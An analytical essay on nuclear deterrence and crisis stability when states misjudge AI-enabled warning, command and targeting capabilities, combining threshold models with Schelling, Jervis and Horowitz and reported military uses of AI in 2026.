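# Deterrence Stability When AI-Enabled Command and Targeting Capabilities Are Misjudged

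## Deterrence and the military systems that now use AI

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. States have long used threats for this purpose, but most of the theory dates from the late 1940s to the mid-1960s, when scholars and officials tried to work out how two countries with nuclear weapons could avoid a nuclear war. They concluded that rivals don't attack each other when each can retaliate after any attack and both know it. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, plan operations and find targets, and some are studying its use in warning of nuclear attack. Such systems could change what each side can do after an attack, as well as what each side believes about that, whether or not the belief is true.

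### The logic of retaliation

Imagine two states, Arden and Belmar, which both have nuclear weapons and both claim the same province. Arden is considering a surprise attack. In the simplest model of deterrence, Arden holds back if

*p × C > q × B*

Here *p* is the probability that Belmar retaliates, *C* is what Arden loses if Belmar does, *q* is the probability that the attack wins the province, and *B* is what the province is worth to Arden. Suppose the province is worth 10 units and the cities that Arden would lose are worth 1,000. Then even if victory is certain (*q* = 1), Arden's expected loss exceeds its expected gain whenever the chance of retaliation is above 1 percent. So a nuclear threat can deter even a rival that doubts anyone would carry it out. But Arden relies on its own estimates of all four quantities, which may be wrong.

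Belmar can try to lower *q* with defences that make the attack likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Nuclear missiles are hard to stop, so nuclear states have relied mostly on punishment, keeping *p* and *C* high. To threaten punishment, Belmar needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. This depends on how many of its weapons survive. If Belmar owns 200 warheads and Arden's attack destroys 180, the remaining 20 can still destroy 20 cities.

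Belmar's retaliatory forces are the submarines, mobile launchers, silos and bombers that would carry out this second strike. Submarines survive by hiding in the ocean, mobile launchers by moving about, and silos by being encased in concrete. Bombers have to be in the air before the missiles land. States that can afford it keep several of these types, so that a rival who learns to find one type has not found them all.

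A counterforce attack targets a rival's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities. The attacker can use nuclear weapons, conventional missiles, anti-submarine weapons or cyber attacks. Suppose Arden came to believe that a counterforce attack would leave Belmar with a single warhead. At 50 units a city, *C* would drop from 1,000 to 50, and the chance of retaliation would have to exceed 20 percent for deterrence to hold. This could happen without any change in Belmar's resolve and, if Arden's belief is mistaken, without Belmar's warheads becoming more vulnerable.

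When both states have a second-strike capability, a full-scale attack by either one ruins both, a situation called mutual assured destruction. The inequality above leaves out another motive for attacking, the fear that the other side is about to attack. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first out of that fear.

### From sensor to weapon

Belmar can use its surviving weapons only if someone notices the attack, someone with authority decides what to do, and the order reaches a crew that can carry it out. The chain from sensor to decision to weapon consists of early warning, command and targeting.

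Early warning comes from satellites, radars and the analysts who assess their data. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) divides the work into detection, warning and attack characterisation, which means judging what kind of attack is under way. There is little time for this, because an intercontinental missile flies for only about half an hour. Erickson (2025), summarising the Pentagon's latest report on the Chinese military, says China's satellites take about 90 seconds to detect a launch and an alert takes three to four minutes to reach a command centre.

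Nuclear command and control includes the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state decides on nuclear use, orders it or prevents it, so it overlaps with early warning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a US Air Force general, lists the five functions in American doctrine: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once the president has decided. Shanahan adds that leaders might have days or weeks for this process, or only minutes under launch on warning, a policy of firing after an attack is detected but before it lands. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that 250 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space support the president's authority over nuclear weapons.

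Targeting means finding an object, identifying it, ranking it against others, matching a weapon to it and checking the result. For a silo, planners can do most of this years in advance. For a mobile launcher that will drive off in twenty minutes, they have to do it immediately, and faster analysis helps most in such cases. Arden would use targeting to hunt Belmar's retaliatory forces, and Belmar would use it to aim its second strike.

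Nuclear and conventional forces often share sensors, communications or bases, which specialists call entanglement. An attack on the conventional side of a shared system also hits the nuclear side. Shanahan points to the "staggering number" of non-nuclear networks and sensors that feed into or could connect with the American nuclear enterprise. AI bought for conventional war may therefore also affect nuclear decisions.

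### Kinds of military AI

The term AI covers several different techniques, which fail in different ways. The oldest are rule-based systems, in which engineers write out what the machine should do for each input. Saltini reports that the United States and the Soviet Union used such automation during the Cold War to plan the logistics of launch orders, target and guide missiles, and pass radar data quickly to decision-makers. Rule-based systems work well when inputs are predictable but less well in confused situations.

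Engineers train a pattern-recognition system by showing a neural network many labelled images or signals until it can classify new ones, though nobody can fully trace how it does so. The best-known military case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that analysts had been spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and that Maven's engineers built models to alert them when an object of interest appeared. In early warning, the same technique could help operators assess a possible launch or spot launch preparations in satellite images.

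Language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so learn to summarise, answer questions and draft plans. They fit most naturally into the command part of the chain, where staffs have too many reports to read and too little time to compare courses of action. They can also produce false statements that sound certain, which a hurried reader may not notice.

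An autonomous weapon can select or engage targets by itself. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) traces the idea to nineteenth-century naval mines and notes that air defences such as Patriot and Iron Dome have long had fully automatic modes. In the Russia-Ukraine war, some drones use AI to acquire their targets because jamming cuts the link to the operator.

Most military AI in use today is decision-support software, which supplies information and proposals while people choose. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), such a system takes in many kinds of data, generates information suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, gives different headquarters the same picture, and connects to older systems so that nobody has to retype data. One system may therefore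 contain pattern recognition, a language model and hand-written rules. A commander who sees a ranked list of targets may not know which of these components produced the ranking.

### What armed forces had fielded by late 2026

The widest documented use of military AI is by the United States, for conventional operations. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support platform, grew out of Project Maven. Its first trial with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people using it could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and by early 2026 every American combatant command held licences. Stanley put the number of users at more than 50,000 in May 2026.

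The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was Maven's largest test. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Maven combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets, and Claude, which was built into Maven, helped planners sort the material and set priorities. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Maven and Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets with exact coordinates before the war, and that they also analysed the results of strikes. AI was used defensively as well, and the head of Air Force special operations credited it with cutting the time to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two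 or three seconds.

Stanley, who was presenting his own office's work to the committee that oversees it, said that targeting timelines fell from days to seconds and that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region fell from weeks to hours. The second figure is probably the better guide to how fast a whole headquarters can work, since people and aircraft do not move in seconds. Neither figure measures accuracy or success. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the American commander had told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, and that Iran was still striking American forces in late November. A strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians. Media accounts attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its own findings,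 so AI's role remains uncertain.

Much less has changed in nuclear forces. Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, that AI in nuclear operations "is clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to its use in planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Their example of continuing progress in the nuclear field was the cybersecurity of command systems. As of September 2025, Shanahan had found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) is more alarming, describing American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into both nuclear and conventional command.

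Some of this disagreement is about words. Rule-based automation has been part of nuclear command for decades, while the newer techniques are mostly used in adjacent systems. Shanahan considers it almost certain that AI in those systems will affect nuclear decisions indirectly. An intelligence assessment drafted with a language model, or an object flagged by Maven's image recognition, could shape the advice a president receives without anyone mentioning AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that direct uses will come first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. Chris McGuire, a former American official whom Schneider interviewed in *Nukes and AI*, wants AI throughout nuclear command except in the decision to use the weapons. Washington and Beijing have both said humans should control that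 decision.

Evidence about China is thinner and of a different kind. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) found that official Chinese documents set out principles but few operational details, so it drew largely on technical journals, media and industry reports. These sources point to AI in missile guidance, radars and early-warning platforms, though outsiders can seldom confirm what a fielded system contains. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) examined Chinese studies that use machine learning to combine data from several sensors into a single assessment of whether a missile is coming. The studies show that researchers linked to the military are working on the problem, but not that China's warning centres use the results. Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China maintains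 an automated system for retaliation.

China's ambitions in conventional command are easier to document. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds that the Chinese military is seeking advanced American-designed chips and using Chinese language models. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes an eventual AI "command brain" and the obstacles to it, including unreliable models and a shortage of trustworthy data and talent. Purchasing requests show what the military wants, and a rival that treated them as proof of working systems would overestimate what China has.

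Russia's use of AI is the least clear of the three. Saltini's 2023 survey of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states cites official sources for the United States, Britain, France and China, but only expert writing for Russia. These experts report that Russia uses AI to guard installations and patrol routes and to support day-to-day and combat management. They also discuss using AI to support retaliation planning and to send launch orders semi-automatically, but only as proposals or possibilities. Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for retaliating after the leadership is lost, predates modern AI, so it is not evidence that Russia uses it.

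### Five premises of stable deterrence

For Arden and Belmar to deter each other reliably, five things have to be true.

1. Enough retaliatory forces survive a first strike. Belmar must still have weapons that can do damage Arden would not accept, and the same must hold the other way round.
2. Orders reach those forces. A submarine that survives but never hears from its government adds nothing to the second strike, unless its crew already has authority to fire.
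3. Warning is reliable. Belmar's satellites, radars and analysts must be able to tell an attack from a false alarm.
4. Leaders have time and control. They must be able to weigh the evidence and choose, including choosing to wait, and no subordinate or machine may fire against their wishes.
5. Each side can judge these things well enough, about its own forces and about its rival's. Belmar could meet the other four conditions in full and still be attacked, if Arden believed that it did not.

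## Crisis stability and the fear of being struck first

Arden and Belmar could both prefer peace to any war and still fight one if each came to believe that the other was about to strike. Once a state expects war anyway, its choice is between striking first and being struck first, and being struck first may look worse.

### What kind of stability

Crisis stability concerns only one motive for striking first, the fear of being struck. If Arden attacks because it wants the province, or a faulty circuit launches a missile, deterrence has failed for a different reason. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) includes a second element in crisis instability, a military advantage from striking first. Without that advantage, a frightened government would have reason to hide its forces but not to use them.

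Arms-race stability means that neither side feels it must enlarge or improve its forces for fear that the other would gain by striking first in a future crisis. The same fear undermines crisis stability, but there governments act on it within minutes or days instead of over years. One kind of stability can improve while the other gets worse. If Belmar doubles its mobile launchers, it has less reason to fire early in a crisis, but Arden may respond by building more missiles.

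Strategic stability is a looser term. Some officials use it to mean crisis stability and arms-race stability together, and others use it for any absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, treats it as essentially a lack of pressure to strike first. By this definition, countries have a stable relationship when they perceive a balance of capabilities and intentions that gives them no need to start or escalate a war, so that any war would be a deliberate choice over core interests. Stability in this sense depends on governments' perceptions, which may not match what their forces can do.

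Crisis stability is about pre-emptive attacks, not preventive ones. A state pre-empts when it believes an attack on it is imminent. It attacks preventively when it expects to be in a worse position later, for instance because its rival will have twice as many missiles in five years.

### The threshold for striking first

The classic analysis is *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), which the economist Thomas Schelling wrote for the RAND Corporation. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, opens the same discussion with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either belief gives him a reason to shoot first.

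We can model how strong such a fear must be before a state acts on it. Suppose Arden must choose between striking and waiting without knowing what Belmar is doing. Arden loses nothing if there is peace, *F* if it alone strikes first, *B* if both strike together, and *L* if it waits and Belmar strikes. Let *p* be Arden's estimate of the chance that Belmar is attacking. (Both *p* and *B* had other meanings in the earlier inequality.) Assume that *F* is above zero, so Arden prefers peace to a successful surprise attack, and that *L* is greater than *B*, so waiting is worse than striking if Belmar attacks.

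If Arden waits, its expected loss is *p × L*. If it strikes, its expected loss is *p × B + (1 − p) × F*. It therefore strikes when

*p × L > p × B + (1 − p) × F*

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *p × (F + L − B) > F*, and so

*p > F / (F + L − B)*

Here *F* is Arden's loss from attacking by mistake, when Belmar was going to stay quiet, and *L − B* is its loss from waiting by mistake, when Belmar was attacking. Schelling derives the same criterion in a footnote, as a ratio of these two losses. The larger *F* is relative to *L − B*, the surer Arden must be that Belmar is attacking before it strikes.

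The table shows two sets of beliefs that Arden might hold, with losses on a scale where 100 is the worst outcome.

| What Arden believes | *F* | *B* | *L* | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belmar can retaliate after any attack | 95 | 97 | 100 | 0.97 |
| AI targeting would disarm Belmar | 20 | 60 | 100 | 0.33 |

When Belmar's retaliation is secure, every nuclear war is close to the worst outcome for Arden, whoever starts it. Arden loses 95 if it attacks by mistake and only 3 if it waits by mistake, so it should hold back unless it is about 97 percent sure that Belmar is attacking. If Arden believes AI targeting would disarm Belmar, it expects to lose 20 from a mistaken attack and 40 from mistaken waiting, so it strikes once it thinks the chance of an attack is above one in three. It expects to lose more than 20 if both strike together, because Belmar would launch some of its weapons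 before Arden's arrive.

In a crisis where Arden's analysts put that chance at 50 percent, waiting has an expected loss of 50 under either set of beliefs. Striking has an expected loss of 96 if Belmar can retaliate, and 40 if Arden can disarm it. The same intelligence about Belmar's intentions therefore leads to opposite decisions.

Smaller gains in targeting matter less. If better sensors cut Arden's loss from a first strike to 70, and its loss when both strike to 85, the threshold would still be 0.82. The threshold falls to dangerous levels only when leaders expect their own losses to be fairly light.

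All these figures reflect leaders' beliefs, which can be wrong. Suppose Arden's leaders believe the second row of the table, but Belmar's submarines would survive a strike, so the true losses are those in the first row. At an estimated 40 percent chance of attack, the leaders calculate an expected loss of 36 from striking and 40 from waiting, so they strike. The true expected loss from striking is about 96. Whether AI can disarm a nuclear rival is a separate question, but a mistaken belief that it can is enough to cause this war. Conversely, a state whose leaders don't trust its real disarming capability would behave as if its threshold were 0.97.

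Arden's confidence in its targeting lowers its own threshold for striking first, and it also makes Belmar more afraid of being attacked. Suppose Belmar too believes that Arden's AI could disarm it, while Arden's own forces remain secure. This vulnerability does little to Belmar's threshold, because striking first would still bring ruinous retaliation. But Belmar's estimate of *p* rises, because it now thinks Arden has a reason to attack. If that estimate gets close enough to certainty, Belmar will strike as well, because *B* is still slightly less than *L*.

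### How fear feeds on itself

The burglar story suggests that a small fear could grow without limit, as each side worries about what the other side worries about. Schelling asked whether this could happen to two players who calculate correctly. One could model the problem as a series of probabilities: that the other side wants to attack, that it thinks I want to attack, that it thinks I think it wants to attack, and so on. Schelling rejected this approach because it gives no way to derive the later probabilities. People would have to guess each one separately, and they can't do that indefinitely.

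Schelling gave each player a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality, error or preferences the other side misjudges, and assumed that both players know both chances. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being attacked by surprise −0.5. With these values, attacking becomes the better policy when the chance exceeds one half. If both players have a 20 percent chance of attacking wrongly, a policy of waiting is worth 0.64 to each and attacking only 0.4, so both choose to wait. If the chance is 80 percent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

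If the original danger is enough to make at least one player attack, both attack. Otherwise, the players can see that they have nothing more to fear than the original danger. There is no gradual build-up between these outcomes. Schelling got the same result when the players took turns. O'Neill finds it ironic that people often assume game theory requires confidence in everyone's rationality, when in this, the first significant game model of international strategy, each side fears that the other will attack irrationally.

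Fear builds up between rivals if it changes how likely each is to attack by mistake. A nervous householder is more likely to shoot, which makes the burglar nervous, which makes the householder more nervous still. Schelling found that warning systems can produce the same effect between calm, calculating governments. A warning system can miss an attack by mistaking a plane for a seagull, or raise a false alarm by mistaking a seagull for a plane. For a given amount of money and ingenuity, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will sensibly accept weaker evidence that one has begun, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and makes the same adjustment.

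A hypothetical example shows how much the strength of this reaction matters. Suppose each side starts a crisis with a 1 percent chance of launching by mistake, and each percentage point in the rival's chance of launching adds half a point to its own. Both chances settle at 2 percent. If each point adds nine-tenths of a point, they settle at 10 percent. If each point adds a full point or more, they never settle. More generally, Schelling's model is stable when the product of the two sides' reaction rates is less than one.

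Even where the process settles, both sides would be safer with less sensitive warning systems. If they were equally likely to attack on purpose, had to have identical systems, and valued peace above a successful surprise attack, they would do best with no warning system. But an agreement to reduce sensitivity would be hard to enforce, because sensitivity depends partly on how long officers will wait to be sure, which a rival can't observe. Schelling suggested that the richer side might instead pay to improve the other's warning system, since the other's false alarm would harm it too.

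Now suppose that neither Arden's AI nor Belmar's can disarm the other, and that each government knows this about its own system. Each has watched the other's purchases and listened to its generals, and puts a 40 percent chance on the other government believing that it has a disarming capability. Arden might reason as follows:

1. If Belmar believes it can disarm Arden, Belmar's threshold is 0.33.
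2. Belmar also sees a 40 percent chance that Arden is under the same illusion.
3. If Belmar expects an Arden under that illusion to strike, its estimate of *p* is 0.40, which is above its threshold, so it strikes.
4. Arden therefore faces up to a 40 percent chance of attack.

Belmar can reason the same way about Arden. Each now fears an attack that depends on a belief neither of them holds. This reasoning is self-supporting but not inevitable. If each expected even a deluded rival to hold back, that rival would have no attack to pre-empt and would hold back.

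On these numbers neither government strikes deliberately, because each knows that its own threshold is 0.97. But few governments would do nothing about a 40 percent chance of nuclear attack. Arden disperses its launchers, puts bombers in the air and tells its warning officers to accept weaker evidence. Belmar sees these preparations but not the reasoning behind them, so it takes them as a sign that Arden does think it can win. It raises its estimate to 60 percent and makes preparations of its own. If this led to war, the trigger would probably be a false alarm.

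### What later models add

In the games above, a first-strike advantage combined with enough fear produces war. But Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identified four general conditions that guarantee nobody strikes first, even when doing so brings an advantage. Powell concluded that analysts had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, when stability depends on several factors acting together.

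The threshold model leaves out the chance to back down. In the case where Arden thinks it can disarm Belmar and sees a 50 percent chance of attack, it expects to lose 40 by striking and 50 by waiting. Giving up a province worth 10 would be better than either if it ended the crisis. This works only if the offer reaches Belmar in time and Belmar believes it.

Powell's result has limits. According to O'Neill, Powell's model assumes that states have complete information. That assumption fails when they misjudge each other's AI. In *Crisis stability games*, Bracken and Shubik (1993) added detail to an existing model of escalation and found that the solution could switch from no pre-emption to pre-emption, depending on how they set up the game and what values they gave the outcomes.

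*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008), a working paper later published as a journal article, examines incomplete information. It separates two motives for attack. The predatory motive is what a state gains by attacking a peaceful rival, and the pre-emptive motive is what it saves by attacking a rival that is itself attacking. If both states know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive determines whether peace can last. In the terms used here, peace is possible whenever *F* is above zero.

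In the model, each state then sees only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace. A government whose estimate falls exactly on the borderline between waiting and attacking has to assume roughly an even chance that its rival will attack, because the rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher. At even odds, waiting makes sense only if the threshold is above one half, which requires *F* to exceed *L − B*. This holds even when the inaccuracy is tiny.

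With secure retaliation, *F* is 95 and *L − B* is 3, so peace passes the test easily. If both states believe they can disarm each other, *F* falls to 20 and *L − B* rises to 40, so peace fails the test. Each state would still lose 20 by attacking a peaceful rival, and neither wants a war, but slight doubt about the other's assessment is enough to cause one.

When the two states differ, peace survives if the product of their *F* values exceeds the product of their *L − B* values. Suppose only Arden believes it has a disarming capability, and Belmar's losses are those of a state facing secure retaliation. The products are then 1,900 and 120, so peace survives. Chassang and Padro i Miquel found more generally that unequal strength can help keep the peace, because the weaker side gains little by striking first and the stronger side has less to fear. The weaker side must still keep enough weapons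 to make an unprovoked attack on it unattractive. These results allow for only slight errors about the value of peace and assume that each side knows the other's losses in war. The model does not cover the possibility that a government is badly wrong about a rival's AI.

Their model also separates weapons by their effects. Weapons that would ruin both sides whoever fires first make peace more likely, because striking first gains nothing. "Disruptive" weapons, which hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker, make war more likely. Nuclear warheads normally belong to the first group. If leaders trusted AI targeting to disarm a rival, the same warheads would become more like disruptive weapons.

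Harm that a war would do to everyone, such as a global famine, normally makes striking first less attractive. Adding 1,000 to each of Arden's three losses in the disarming case raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.96. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do all the mental work humans can. In Tan's model, the prospect of a shared catastrophe does not slow the race, because a developer that waits will suffer the catastrophe anyway if its rival goes ahead. The conclusions differ because Tan assumes by default that the rival will go ahead, and shared harm can restrain a state only while it thinks its rival may hold back. The threshold model gives the same result as Tan's when *p* reaches 1, because Arden then suffers the extra 1,000 whether it strikes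 or waits, and only the difference between *B* and *L* affects its choice.

### How often states pre-empt

Pre-emptive wars have been rarer than we would expect if the fear of being struck were as powerful as these models allow. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen* (1995), Dan Reiter found only three between 1816 and 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. No nuclear state has launched a pre-emptive nuclear strike, despite several severe crises. A government that strikes first gives up any chance that the crisis will end peacefully. It also takes the blame for the war and may lose allies as a result.

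*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a larger figure. It classes between 19 and 33 percent of 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars as pre-emptive or preventive, depending on the coding rules, with a best estimate of 29 percent, or about 23 wars. The share was between 15 and 18 percent for 1815–1900 and rose to between 30 and 39 percent after 1945. But these figures combine pre-emptive wars with preventive ones, in which a state attacks to stop a rival from growing stronger and may not fear an imminent attack. They are compatible with Reiter's finding if most of the wars were preventive.

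Reiter's finding is good evidence that fear alone does not routinely turn crises into wars, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if leaders thought they could disarm a nuclear rival. With secure retaliation the threshold is 0.97, so the model predicts that pre-emption will be extremely rare. The United States and the Soviet Union were in roughly that position for much of the nuclear age, so their restraint tells us little about how leaders would behave with a threshold of 0.33.

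Leaders may also avoid crises they know are dangerous. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) models two states whose incentive to strike first depends on the other's second-strike capability and on what each expects of the other. In the model, an incentive for either side to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war between them much less likely. Pre-emption could then be rare partly because states are careful when the danger is greatest, but they have to recognise the danger first. If Arden doesn't know that Belmar's leaders feel close to being disarmed, it has no reason to be more careful.

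The most important reply to Reiter is that a count of wars leaves out what a frightened government can do short of attacking. It can put its forces on alert, as the Soviet Union did during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and again during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983. It can adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation, which gives a subordinate or a machine authority in advance to fire under stated conditions. All three make sense for a government that does not want to start a war but doubts that its forces or leaders would survive a first strike. They also make a mistaken launch more likely, by leaving less time to check a warning or by letting more people or machines decide to fire.

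The Soviet Perimeter system was a response to this kind of doubt. According to Horowitz, most accounts suggest that if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to strike. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

Horowitz expects states to make similar choices about AI. The less confident a government is in its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to use AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. On this view, a rumour that a rival's AI can find submarines could push a government towards automated retaliation even if the rumour is false. Horowitz adds that nobody can yet test such predictions properly because the integration of AI into nuclear systems is at too early a stage.

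## Four ways to misjudge a military capability

A government deciding whether to strike relies on its beliefs about its own armed forces and its rival's. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that such beliefs often differ both from the facts and from what the other side believes. Leaders seldom notice the difference, because they assume their opponents see the world as they do.

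### Capability and intention

A state can misjudge a rival's capability, meaning what its forces can do, or its intentions, meaning how its government would act in situations that have not yet arisen. In the 1930s Britain made both mistakes about the German air force. British planners overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, because they extrapolated from a few raids in the First World War and never commissioned a competing study. They also expected Hitler to bomb London as soon as war began, although Germany had designed its air force mainly to support ground troops.

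In the threshold model, beliefs about capability determine Arden's losses, and beliefs about intention determine its estimate of *p*. But each kind of belief affects the other. A government that already thinks its rival is hostile will see the rival's new weapon as preparation for an attack, and the rival may not realise this. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) found that leaders with peaceful intentions usually expect others to recognise those intentions. In 1950, as American troops advanced towards the Chinese border in Korea, Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought China would stay out because it understood that the United States was no threat, but China intervened. If Arden buys AI targeting for a conventional war, it could make the same mistake about how Belmar will react.

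Jervis thought war was especially likely when a state underestimates its rival's strength and exaggerates the rival's hostility. In *Misperception and the Causes of War*, Levy (1983) identified several ways misperception can lead to war, including military overconfidence, arms races, pre-emptive strikes and a failure to prepare.

### Too high and too low

The same mistake has different effects depending on whether the capability helps a state disarm its rival or helps it survive an attack and retaliate.

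| Arden's mistake | About the ability to disarm | About the ability to survive and retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Rates its own too high | Is tempted to strike | Feels safe and leaves weaknesses unrepaired |
| Rates its own too low | Holds back from striking | Fears a first strike and goes on alert |
| Rates Belmar's too high | Fears a first strike and goes on alert | Holds back from striking |
| Rates Belmar's too low | Feels safe and leaves weaknesses unrepaired | Is tempted to strike |

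**Rating one's own capability too high.** Suppose Belmar has 60 mobile launchers, and Arden's targeting system found 95 percent of launchers in tests. In a crisis, Belmar hides 40 launchers in tunnels and parks 40 inflatable decoys in the open, which the software can't distinguish from real launchers. Arden's satellites can now see 60 objects that look like launchers. The system finds 57 of them, the number Arden expected, so nothing in its output alerts Arden's leaders to the decoys. They believe a strike would leave Belmar with three launchers, but it would leave 41.

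The danger of this mistake depends on what else Arden believes. If Arden is content with the status quo, it may never act on the mistake. Jervis thought military optimism most dangerous in leaders who see little hope of a settlement and expect their military position to get worse. Such leaders may even persuade themselves that they can win now, because otherwise they would have no way out.

**Rating one's own capability too low.** Belmar's leaders might read that AI has made the oceans transparent, lose faith in submarines that are actually safe, and adopt launch on warning despite its risks. Americans had a similar worry in the early 1980s, when some analysts calculated that a Soviet attack could destroy most of the Minuteman missiles in their silos. Jervis objected that these calculations assumed a perfectly coordinated salvo of hundreds of missiles, and that missiles would be as accurate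 in war as on test ranges, where gravity is slightly different. Soviet planners who trusted the same calculations would have overrated their own forces.

The opposite happens if Arden underrates a system that really could disarm Belmar. It holds back, and its mistake helps to keep the peace.

**Rating a rival's capability too high.** After the first day of American strikes on Iran, Belmar's generals might conclude that a system like Maven could find their launchers too. If they overlooked that Maven had identified hundreds of targets before the war, they would put their forces on alert needlessly.

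Exaggerating a rival's power to retaliate makes a state more cautious. Jervis used the term self-deterrence for cases where imagined dangers hold a state back, and his main example was Britain's fear of German bombers. This fear made Britain reluctant to confront Hitler, so the peace it produced was a bad one. The fear lasted partly because it was useful to several groups. The Royal Air Force used the power of bombing to justify its existence as a separate service, supporters of appeasement could point to how destructive a war would be, and opponents of appeasement could demand rearmament. Officials who want money for military AI have a similar reason to believe that a rival's AI is powerful.

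Policymakers may also assume too readily that a rival's automation works. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) presented British members of parliament and members of the public with a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia, backed by various nuclear threats. The public thought an accidental launch more likely when the threat relied on an automated system, but the members of parliament did not.

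**Rating a rival's capability too low.** Arden might expect Belmar's command system to collapse once its headquarters is destroyed, unaware that Belmar's software can reroute orders through any surviving links. Arden would then attack and suffer the retaliation it had ruled out. If Arden instead underrated Belmar's ability to attack, it would neglect its own defences, as France did in 1940, when few people expected a rapid German armoured advance to defeat it. This second mistake could give Belmar, rather than Arden, a reason to start a war.

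### Over-trust, under-trust and calibration

Horowitz argues that these errors tend to come in a certain order as a technology matures. He distinguishes three periods:

1. In the automation bias period, people think the technology works better than it does. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence and one's own judgment. Horowitz's examples include the Patriot air-defence crews who fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 because they trusted the system's identification of targets.
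2. In the trust gap period, accidents and disappointments have lowered expectations while the technology has kept improving, so people trust it less than they should. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loaders. In a more recent survey, soldiers wanted air support from crewed aircraft even when drones had identical capabilities.
3. In the calibrated period, experience has brought expectations into line with performance.

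Horowitz considers the first period the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because a military might trust an unready algorithm with early warning or take risks in a crisis because it believes it has surveillance advantages that it lacks. The danger is greatest when enthusiasm gets a system deployed before engineers have solved its reliability problems. In the second period, officers might ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm, though a little distrust can be useful because it makes people check.

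The model is a conceptual sketch, and Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a hype period. Military AI also changes quickly. Officers may learn over several years when to trust one version of a targeting system and then receive an update that fails on different inputs, so they may never stay calibrated for long.

Horowitz follows one group of users at a time, but deterrence involves two states, which may be in different periods. American officers have used AI targeting in a major war and Chinese officers have not, so the two groups have probably learned different lessons about what such systems can do.

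Suppose Arden trusts its targeting system too much, while Belmar has a trust gap, meaning it trusts the software that disperses and hides its launchers too little. Both then wrongly believe that Arden could disarm Belmar. Arden becomes bolder and Belmar more nervous. Sharing the mistake makes matters worse, because neither side's behaviour gives the other a reason to doubt it.

If Belmar is calibrated instead, it knows that its decoys would defeat Arden's system. It therefore feels safe and may refuse to back down in a crisis, expecting Arden to see that an attack would be suicidal, which Arden doesn't. To predict what Arden will do, Belmar needs to know what Arden thinks its system can do, which is harder to learn than what the system can actually do. Calibrated officers may be particularly likely to miss this if they assume the other side has learned the same lessons they have.

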